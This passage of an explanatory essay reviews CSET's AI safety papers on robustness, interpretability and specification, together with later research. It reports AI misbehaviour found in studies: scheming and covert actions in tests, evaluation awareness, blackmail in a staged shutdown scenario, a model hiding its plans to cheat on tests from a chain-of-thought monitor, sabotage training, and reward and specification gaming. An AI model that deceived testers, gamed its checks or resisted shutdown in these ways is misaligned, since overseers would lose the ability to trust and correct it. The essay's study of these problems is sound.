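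The guarantee holds only if tomorrow is the same sort of day as the days before it. It disappears under distribution shift, and Rudner and Toner point out that it is often impossible to tell that a shift has happened. Even without a shift, the forecasts could fail on the days when people may most need them, because the 95 percent is an average over all days. If one day in twenty is stormy, the forecasts could be wrong on every stormy day and the guarantee would still hold.

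All four methods run into the same difficulty on unfamiliar inputs. Rudner and Toner still judged that they improve confidence estimates in most settings, and recommended them as an additional layer of safety, provided that operators do not trust the estimates too much. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which reviewed published research with large-scale risks in mind, cited their paper when noting that recognising an unusual situation remains an unsolved problem. The review made this point about fail-safes, which are no use if the system cannot detect when to trigger them.

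### How sure a chatbot sounds

Confidence is harder to measure in language models because one answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a model assigns them separate probabilities. Rudner and Toner cite a method by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar that asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures the spread between groups. Nine answers that mean Paris and one that means Lyon suggest the model is fairly sure. Like an ensemble, the method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

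The early evidence was mixed. Rudner and Toner also cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on such questions were close to calibrated at first but clearly worse after the later training that made it a better assistant. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”*, a one-page summary of the 2024 paper, called research on language models "especially nascent".

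In September 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that the usual tests encourage chatbots to guess when they are unsure. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know" always rewards guessing. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, a guess would be worthwhile only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. Training also shapes the confidence a chatbot expresses in words, which may differ from the probabilities inside the model. When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, that answer could also be wrong.

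### Whether alignment depends on robustness

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that adversarial examples matter for misalignment, even though an image classifier has no aims, because developers use one machine-learning system to train another. Many chatbots learn from a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A reward model is in effect a classifier of good and bad answers, and its adversarial examples are answers that it rates highly and people would not. An image classifier is in danger only if somebody attacks it, but a reward model is under attack throughout training because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores best.

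Suppose the reward model is badly wrong about one answer in a million, and gives those answers its highest scores. A system that tries ten answers at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one, but a system that tries ten million will almost certainly find one, and training will then make that kind of answer more common. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and FAR.AI observed that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid training procedure.

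FAR.AI accepted that it helps for people to correct the reward model whenever they notice a bad answer with a high score, but thought a capable system might find new errors faster than people could correct them, or learn to give answers that fool the people too. Developers can also use an ensemble of reward models and count only the lowest score, but this fails when the models share a mistake. FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as high for training with a reward model and lower for training a system to imitate people, since imitation gives the system less incentive to find errors. In March 2023, FAR.AI's subjective estimates were a 20 percent chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society and a 35 percent chance of never solving it.

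*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also counts adversarial robustness as protection against objectives that only approximate what people want, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* includes attacks by other AI systems among the threats that robustness should guard against. The usual division between safety and security fits such cases badly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns misaligned objectives to safety and deliberate attacks to security, much as engineers use error-correcting codes against noise and cryptography against eavesdroppers. A system that learns to exploit its own reward model belongs to both, because it searches for weak points as an attacker would, even though its designers never meant it to be one.

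A robust system can still be misaligned. If the imagined complaint handler that learned to hide the complaint form had perfectly calibrated predictions and no odd input could confuse it, it would still hide the form, and would be better at judging where customers won't look. Calibration makes a system's predictions more reliable without changing what it uses them for. The handler might also be harder to catch, because testers often expose bad behaviour by finding an unusual input that sets it off. Similarly, after a distribution shift, a system may keep all its skill in the new setting while pursuing a goal that only happened to match the right one in training.

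These arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. A reward model that isn't robust will train a system to do the wrong thing, but a robust one can too if people rated the answers badly. FAR.AI made a similar distinction. It was most concerned about weaknesses in the systems that do the training and checking, and thought that an aligned system would not necessarily be dangerous just because outsiders could exploit it. Robustness is therefore necessary for aligning systems that learn from a reward model, but far from sufficient.

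The uncertainty paper could easily have introduced policymakers to this argument, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, the paper's opening example, with a reward model. But Rudner and Toner used ChatGPT to illustrate uneven performance. It could find bugs in computer code, yet gave the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal. They kept the three categories from 2021, which a note before the introduction restates, and moved from ChatGPT to calibration without mentioning misaligned aims or loss of control. Uncertainty can be explained without either, and a short paper has to leave things out. Still, they opened with the system that brought worries about advanced AI to a wide public, and they described its problem as the same one driverless cars have with snow.

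## Interpretability: understanding a system as a means of assurance

A doctor may need to know why a model gave its answer about a patient, even when the answer is right. A confidence score can indicate that the model may be wrong, but it doesn't explain the answer. Rudner and Toner's third paper, from March 2021, addressed this problem through *interpretability*, the study of how to understand why a machine-learning system produces its outputs. They presented interpretability as a route to assurance, which their overview had narrowed to understanding a system, leaving out the means to stop it.

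### Decisions that somebody has to explain

Many laws and institutions assume that a person harmed by a decision can ask for the reasons. Rudner and Toner give three examples: a job candidate who sues for discrimination, a bank customer with a low credit limit, and a soldier who must explain their actions to a court-martial. In each case, someone can investigate how the decision was made and compare it with a standard. If a deep neural network set the credit limit, the bank can show the customer the application form and the final score, but may not know how one led to the other. Rudner and Toner conclude that existing institutions can safely use machine learning for high-stakes decisions only if human operators can interpret it.

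The Key Concepts in AI Safety papers contrast neural networks with two kinds of system that people can follow. One is an older type of autopilot that works by rules a person wrote, such as lifting the nose if it drops or rolling a little to the right if the plane banks left. After an odd manoeuvre, an engineer can check the record to see which condition triggered which response.

The other is a *linear model*, for example one that predicts a salary from a worker's age and schooling:

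salary = b + w₁ × age + w₂ × years of schooling

Training sets the parameters b, w₁ and w₂. Because w₁ applies only to age and w₂ only to schooling, a person can see what each variable contributes. Rudner and Toner add that if the parameter for age is much higher than the one for schooling, the model treats age as the more important influence on salary. That holds only if the two variables vary on the same scale. For example, a model might add $800 for each year of age and $3,000 for each year of schooling. If workers typically differ by 12 years in age and 3 years in schooling, a typical difference in age changes the prediction by 800 × 12 = $9,600, and a typical difference in schooling changes it by 3,000 × 3 = $9,000. Age matters slightly more, although its parameter is about a quarter the size of the one for schooling. Measuring schooling in months would cut its parameter to 250 without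 changing any predictions.

The slip doesn't damage their argument, since one multiplication corrects it. A deep network can't be corrected this way, because each parameter affects the output only in combination with many others. Even so, Rudner and Toner object to calling these networks "black boxes", because researchers understand the mathematical operations and can look up any parameter. But researchers lack a way to connect millions or billions of numbers to the things people care about, such as why a model mistook a cat for a dog.

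The wording matters because anyone who has a network's parameters can measure every number inside it and change any of them to see what happens. Most of the later progress in interpretability depends on doing this. But "black box" is still a fair description for a regulator or customer who can use a company's model only over the internet.

### Which pixels affect the answer

A *saliency map* marks the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. In Rudner and Toner's examples, the model identifies a dog from the dog itself, but identifies a sailboat partly from the ocean. An engineer who sees the second map might wonder whether the model would recognise a sailboat on a trailer.

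The simplest way to draw such a map uses the same kind of slopes as an adversarial attack, except that they measure how the score for one answer, such as "dog", changes with each number in the picture:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the picture and S is the score for "dog". The pixels with the steepest slopes appear brightest on the map.

A slope describes only the effect of a small change, which can mislead. Suppose the score for "dog" rises by 1 for each unit of fur in the picture until it reaches 1, and then stays level. In a picture with two units of fur, slightly more or less makes no difference. The slope is zero and the map leaves the fur dark, even though the fur is the entire reason for the score. A method called *integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the slope over a series of pictures that runs from a blank one, x̄, to the real one:

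E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the amount of fur rises from zero to two units. The slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the two units of fur gives 1, which is the full score.

### Maps that ignored the model

By 2018 researchers had invented many methods for drawing saliency maps, and often judged the methods by whether the maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all.

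One test of saliency maps replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and redrew the map at each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still highlights the same parts of the picture can't be explaining what the network learned.

In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95 percent of these labels right. It could do that only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. For example, if a network trained on medical scans with random diagnoses gives the same "explanation" as one trained on the real diagnoses, the explanation has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

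Plain slopes passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which measures slopes at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes while working back through the network, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. In its map for a picture of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so somebody looking at the map would probably not have noticed anything wrong, even though its positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones.

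They also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and its pictures looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. People who see a bird's outline in a saliency map may think it shows why the model answered "bird", when it only shows the bird's outline in the image.

*Sanity Checks* did not settle which methods to trust. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each model. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) still counted only two of the original methods as fully passing the original tests. Passing is also weak evidence that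 a method can be trusted, because a map that changes when the model changes may still be wrong about why the model gave its answer, and nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with.

Rudner and Toner cite the 2018 experiment in an endnote but don't give its result. The maps they print came from a 2014 paper that used plain slopes, a method that passed the experiment, so their examples are sound. But they tell readers that a saliency map shows which part of an image prompted the system's decision. An official who learned this would have no reason to ask a vendor which method drew the map, or to request the same map from an untrained copy of the model.

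### What the parts of a network detect

*Feature visualisation* examines the network itself rather than its output for a single picture. The computer starts with an image of random specks and, keeping the network's parameters fixed, adjusts the image step by step to make one part of the network respond as strongly as possible. The result is an exaggerated version of whatever that part detects. Rudner and Toner reproduce examples by Chris Olah and two colleagues in which early layers of an image classifier detect lines, middle layers detect textures and later layers detect objects.

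Rudner and Toner were not satisfied with this method either, because such pictures do not help an operator judge whether a system is accurate, fair or reliable. Even if a picture makes clear that one unit in the network detects dogs' snouts, it doesn't show what the network does with that information, or whether the unit also responds to car bumpers. In their view, full understanding would also require knowing how the training data and learning algorithm had shaped the model, and whether different training would have produced a different one.

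Olah and others developed this line of work into *mechanistic interpretability*, now a substantial field, which tries to work out a network's internal computation step by step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., September 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities to describe the problems the field had yet to solve.

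### The advice to use simpler models

Rudner and Toner were unsure when, "or even if", anyone would be able to deploy truly interpretable deep learning. In the meantime, they wrote, the best option might be to use simpler models whenever possible. They cited the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should build understandable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. Rudin called it a myth that an understandable model must be less accurate.

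This is still good advice for the bank. A credit application is a short table of numbers, and a simple model may predict from it about as well as a complicated one. But nobody has a simple model that can hold a conversation or write a computer program, so when ChatGPT appeared, twenty months after the paper, companies had no interpretable alternative. "Whenever possible" allows for such cases, but the advice gave policymakers nothing to ask of a company that could not use a simpler model.

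### Whether explanations help anyone

An explanation may describe a model correctly and still not help the person who reads it. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, which Rudner co-wrote and CSET published in early 2025, reviews how researchers check their explanations. Werner (2025) covered it that March in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*. The review examined recommendation systems, which often come with explanations such as "because you watched this film".

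The review found five ways of checking an explanation: case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjustments to a system's settings, surveys, and trials in actual use. Researchers much more often tested whether a system did what they had designed it to do than whether it worked as intended in the real world. For the film service, the first kind of test would check that the system displays a film the viewer had watched, and the second would check whether the message helps viewers choose. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”* recommended investing in standards for such evaluations and in people able to judge them, but noted that the results might not carry over to other research areas.

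The review also found that researchers did not clearly distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability". In 2021, Rudner and Toner had complained about the field's loose vocabulary, although they themselves treated the two words as synonyms.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7 percent of the total, had run a study with people. The search could have missed studies described in other words. But according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, fewer than a dozen of about 1,000 papers that never mentioned people offered any validation. If that rate held for all the rest, the total would still be below 2 percent. Some methods are tools for engineers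 and don't need such a study, but a paper that claims to make a system understandable to people should usually include one.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* argues that tools for explaining a finished model have had little influence on developers, experts and decision-makers because there is no agreed definition of an explanation. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes a recurring pattern in which a technique becomes popular and critics then find its blind spots. This happened with saliency maps, and the essay reports similar criticism of mechanistic interpretability.

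### A system that notices the test

Every method in the 2021 paper depends on the system behaving the same way whether or not it is being examined. That was a reasonable assumption for an image classifier, which gives the same answer to the same picture in a laboratory and on the road. But a language model that processes a whole situation before acting may detect signs that the situation is artificial. Rudner and Toner did not consider *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Six months later, Hendrycks and colleagues warned of covert behaviour but gave no example from machine learning.

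The effect on testing is easy to calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real situations, recognises a share a of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Then

observed rate of misbehaviour = r × (1 − a)

If a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it treats as real, but detects 90 percent of tests and behaves well in them, testers will see misbehaviour in 1 percent of tests and think the model is ten times safer than it is. More tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. A saliency map wouldn't help either, because it explains the answer the model gave, not the one it would have given if it had treated the situation as real.

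By September 2025, researchers had direct evidence of behaviour consistent with *scheming*, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported this behaviour in controlled tests of several companies' leading models. OpenAI had developed the tests with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The two organisations also trained OpenAI's models to reason about written principles before acting. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, this cut covert actions from around 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

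Some of the thirtyfold reduction may reflect better behaviour only in tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself lowered the rate of covert action. The two percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much of the reduction it explains. Evaluators have begun to look for the problem directly. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists evaluation awareness among the things Apollo assessed in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that same month.

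### Reading what a model writes

The researchers knew about this recognition because the models had written it down. Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or a second model can read this reasoning and look for signs of trouble without interpreting any parameters. Rudner and Toner did not anticipate this kind of access in 2021, when they described systems unable to explain their decisions.

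This works only if the reasoning is honest and reasonably complete. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, and a second model caught it by reading the plan. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model stopped writing many of them down but kept cheating. Developers who want to keep this kind of monitoring therefore have to avoid penalising the misbehaviour they find in a model's reasoning. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected considerably more misbehaviour than those that saw only its actions and answers.

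A model's account of itself can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention earlier Anthropic research in which a model asked to add two numbers described a method that had little to do with the one it used. They compare this with experiments in which people sincerely give false reasons for their own choices. Similarly, a bank's chatbot might give a customer a fluent and satisfying explanation of their credit limit that isn't the real reason for it.

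### Reading what a model does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for finding words that a model has not written but is ready to use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, starts from the same mathematical idea as a saliency map, a slope. This time the slope runs from the activity inside the network to what the model may write. At each layer a language model holds a long list of numbers, h, for every word or part of a word it has read. From the list at the last layer, h_final, it chooses what to write next. For each layer, the researchers calculated

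J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over later positions in the text and over a thousand different texts. Multiplying a particular h by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words that this activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out a general readiness to use a word, as opposed to its role in one sentence.

The researchers tested these readings by changing them, which is a stronger check than asking whether they look plausible. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the reading but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

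Gurnee and colleagues also applied the method to evaluation awareness. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before it had written anything. The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 such words and word fragments. After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, about 7 percent.

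In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But the original tests had understated the risk. If the model had recognised the test only in the 71 percent of runs where it said so, the formula above would predict about four blackmail attempts in the unaltered runs, but there were none. The model may have recognised the test in other runs without saying so. Removing the patterns may also have affected its judgement in some other way.

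The method also revealed other things that did not appear in the models' responses. When a tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the model ignored them without comment, but the readings contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The readings for a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code contained "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests. Those researchers already knew what was wrong with the model, but an auditor who does not know must decide which of many suggestive words matter.

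Gurnee and colleagues did not claim that the method is enough to monitor a model's alignment. It reads only concepts that have a single-token name, and much of what a model does bypasses these patterns. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the patterns, the model named French as the language of a passage but went on writing fluent Spanish. A harmful habit could also become automatic enough to bypass the patterns. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on another developer's open model. In his part of the commentary that Dehaene and colleagues wrote at Anthropic's invitation, he said he expected the method to be useful for suggesting what auditors should investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

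Understanding a model in this way can also help control it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write honest reflections when interrupted and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions, in cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honest" had become more prominent in the readings, and removing the patterns for such words raised the score to 0.22. The researchers trained the model on its written reflections and used the readings only to see what had changed. Training directly on the readings could repeat the problem OpenAI found with written reasoning, if the model learned to keep the behaviour without showing it in the readings.

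## Specification: the paper closest to alignment

Rudner and Toner's fourth paper, from December 2021, covers specification, the last of their three categories. It explains one way a model could serve the wrong goal even if an engineer could follow every step of its reasoning and found no other fault. Designers usually convey what they want by writing an objective function, and Rudner and Toner argued that this forces them to settle for a *proxy*, a simplified stand-in for what they want.

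### The robot and the mug

The paper's main example is a robot that carries a mug. The *ideal specification* is the designer's intention for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The *design specification* is the expression the designer writes, which encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does in use.

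This design already leaves something out, because nothing in it concerns the state of the mug. Suppose the designer writes

score = −t − 0.5e − 20c

where t is the time in seconds, e is the distance in centimetres between the mug and its proper place, and c is the number of other objects the robot comes too close to. If the robot sets the mug down gently in exactly the right place after 12 seconds, it scores −12. If it drops the mug from a height after 8 seconds and leaves the pieces 2 centimetres off, it scores −9. Training will therefore favour dropping the mug.

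The designer can add a penalty for breakages, but other omissions will remain. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The height from which the robot drops the mug is one of these remaining variables. If the robot saves a little time for every centimetre it doesn't lower its arm, it will drop the mug from as high as it can. Rudner and Toner kept Russell's comparisons with King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, but left out his argument about variables.

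They gave several reasons why good proxies are hard to find. Simple equations describe complicated goals poorly, systems have trouble learning objectives that depend on many decisions in a row, and a system may face situations its designer didn't foresee. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a version of this last problem mathematically. Its proxy reward depends on what the designer wants but carries no further information about the environment where the agent will act, as if the designer had written the rules for the mug without visiting the kitchen.

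### How good the examples are

*Specification gaming* means meeting the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. The example with the best evidence is the boat that went round in circles, because OpenAI reported it from its own experiment in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the game, CoastRunners, score by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

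Engineers had a remedy for this particular fault. DeepMind (2020) explained the circling as the effect of a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps along the way, which can change the best strategy unless it is *potential-based*. In its simplest form, a potential-based reward is

extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

where Φ might be the distance the boat has travelled along the course. The boat gains 50 points by going 50 metres forward and loses them when it comes back, so a full circle earns nothing. The remedy works only if the designer can write down a good measure of progress, which is much easier for a racecourse than for, say, a satisfying conversation.

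The evidence for the tic-tac-toe program is an anecdote. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories from researchers, traces it to a 1997 competition in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. The game was five in a row on an infinitely large board. One program evolved to request a square extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The mechanism is plausible, but the story was published 21 years later, with no figure more exact than "a lot of wins".

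CSET's version of the Amazon case does not match its source. Rudner and Toner wrote that Amazon trained a résumé-screening tool on the résumés of people it had hired, which made similarity to past hires the proxy goal. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the models learned from résumés people had submitted over ten years, most of them men. Citing five unnamed people, he wrote that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. But he did not describe the objective function, so CSET's explanation is partly a guess, and unbalanced data might account for the bias equally well. His sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and gave results "almost at random", which does not sound like a system skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Amazon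 said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Social media is the example with the largest possible consequences and the most disputed evidence. Rudner and Toner wrote that "it appears" that disinformation and extremist content can be very engaging for some users, so a system trained to maximise engagement learns to recommend it. They relied on newspaper and magazine reports. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a researcher whose work they also cite, made much the same argument in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), saying that engineers had often misjudged the incentives they gave their systems. A 2023 study in *Science Advances* by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked what people watched on YouTube. It found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group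 who already held resentful opinions and often subscribed to the channels, and that recommendations rarely led other people to them. But the data were from 2020, after YouTube had changed its system, so the study cannot show what happened before the change.

Rudner and Toner advised policymakers not to worry much about faults like those in the boat and simulated robot examples, since engineers usually catch them before anyone uses the system. They were more concerned about subtle misspecifications that become apparent only after a long time or at large scale. The advice was sensible, but it means the examples with the best evidence mattered least to their readers.

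### Learning from people instead of a formula

Designers can avoid writing a bad formula by having the system imitate people instead, a method called *learning from demonstrations*. A driverless car, for example, can learn from records of human driving. OpenAI had suggested this method for the boat, because nearly all human players try to finish the race. Rudner and Toner point out that the method cannot take a system beyond what people can demonstrate, so it doesn't help with a robot whose body is nothing like a human's.

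A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. In *learning from human feedback*, people judge what a system does, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, then

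P(person prefers A) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

This is the same formula that turned a classifier's raw scores into probabilities for "cat" and "dog", applied here to clips. If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that the person will choose A. Training again uses the penalty −ln p, which is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. If they choose B, the computer adjusts the parameters to bring the totals closer together or reverse them. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

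Meanwhile the agent practises, using the predicted reward as its score, and people compare new clips from its latest attempts. They give feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent does, and the reward model scores the rest.

The backflip experiment used a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. After 900 comparisons between clips of its movements, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another, though nobody had written a formula for a backflip. CSET credits the feedback to "human labelers", but the researchers compared the clips themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well untrained people would have done. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later tried the method with 350 annotations, aiming for as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and got one. It used less than half as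 much feedback, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The evidence from ordinary contractors is broader. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to nearly match the results of training on the true reward. Most of the comparisons came from contractors who had seen only a sentence or two about the task. Results on Atari games varied more. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

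Christiano and colleagues also found a form of specification gaming that CSET does not mention. When they collected human comparisons only early in training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. It was exploiting a reward learned from human feedback, much as other agents exploit reward formulas written by designers. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

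### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* keeps the designer's formula but treats it as a clue to what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, then sends it into a world that also contains lava, which she hadn't thought of.

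Suppose her stated reward gives 10 points for reaching the target and takes away 1 for each square of dirt crossed. The software happens to treat lava as dirt. A short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, for a total of 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. A longer route crosses eight squares of dirt, for a total of 10 − 8 = 2. A robot that takes the reward literally will go through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write this one. They assume that

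P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good, by the true reward, the behaviour is that the stated reward produces on the training maps. The number β stands for how skilled the designer is. Alice's training maps had grass, and her stated reward kept the robot off it, so it is unlikely that she secretly likes grass. But they had no lava. Whether a square of lava is really worth −20, −1 or +18 to her, the stated reward would have served her equally well in training. If the three values were equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely.

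Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. The three values make the short route worth −13, 6 or 25, with an average of 6, as before. The long route is still worth 2, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot judges each route by its worst plausible reward. The short route then counts as −13 and the long one as 2, so the robot takes the long route. They acknowledged that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold for the same reason.

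In their simulations, this kept robots out of the lava much more often, even when Alice's software had no category for lava. But the worlds were small grids with simple reward formulas, and the method did considerably worse when the robot had to rely on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

CSET summarises the method as producing more "risk-averse and correction-seeking behavior" because the system is uncertain about its objective. However, the caution came from the planning rule, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left having the system ask the designer questions for future work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea. "Correction-seeking" would better describe *The Off-Switch Game*, another 2017 paper by four of the same researchers. Suppose a robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner, who knows which it is. Acting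 at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. Letting the owner decide is worth 5 on average, because half the time the owner allows an action worth 10 and half the time the owner stops the robot, which is worth 0. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects the owner to make mistakes, waiting is worse than acting.

Rudner and Toner warned that all these methods were too difficult or too expensive for many uses and offered no guarantees. They called for research that would provide some. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* later showed how hard that is. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if a system can never do better by the proxy while doing worse by the true reward. Merely ranking outcomes in the right order is not enough:

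| Quality of work | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 10 |
| Passable | 9 | 2 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

A system that always does passable work earns 9 in true reward and 2 by the proxy. If it switches to excellent work half the time and useless work the other half, it earns 5 by both measures, so the proxy score rises while the true reward nearly halves. When a system can mix its behaviour in any proportions, every useful proxy can be hacked unless it amounts to the true reward on another scale. Guarantees against this become possible if the system can choose from only a limited set of strategies, which fits CSET's advice to keep machine learning to restricted settings.

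### How near the paper comes to alignment

Rudner and Toner describe the ideal specification as an objective "fully aligned with the human designer's desires". They also write that close alignment between the ideal and revealed specifications is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI. Alignment researchers work on this problem and describe it in nearly the same words. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues from that September, defined alignment research as building models that "represent and safely optimize difficult-to-specify human values". CSET never mentions that alignment is the name of a research field, so an official who wanted to learn more would not have known what to look up.

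The works that CSET cites explicitly connect specification to alignment. Christiano and colleagues begin with concern about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present inverse reward design as a contribution to "the value alignment problem". CSET uses the fairy tales from Russell's comment but omits his argument, in the same comment, that a capable system has a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources.

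Rudner and Toner wrote that specification problems "may begin to bite" as more advanced systems take on complex tasks in complex settings, and asked researchers to consider worst cases and build in more human supervision. Their stated reason for concern was the growing complexity of the work. They did not suggest that a more capable system might be harder to correct.

### The right objective and the wrong goal

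A system trained on a correct objective can also learn a different goal that fits the training data equally well, a problem called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first reported experiments on it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* in May 2021, seven months before CSET's paper.

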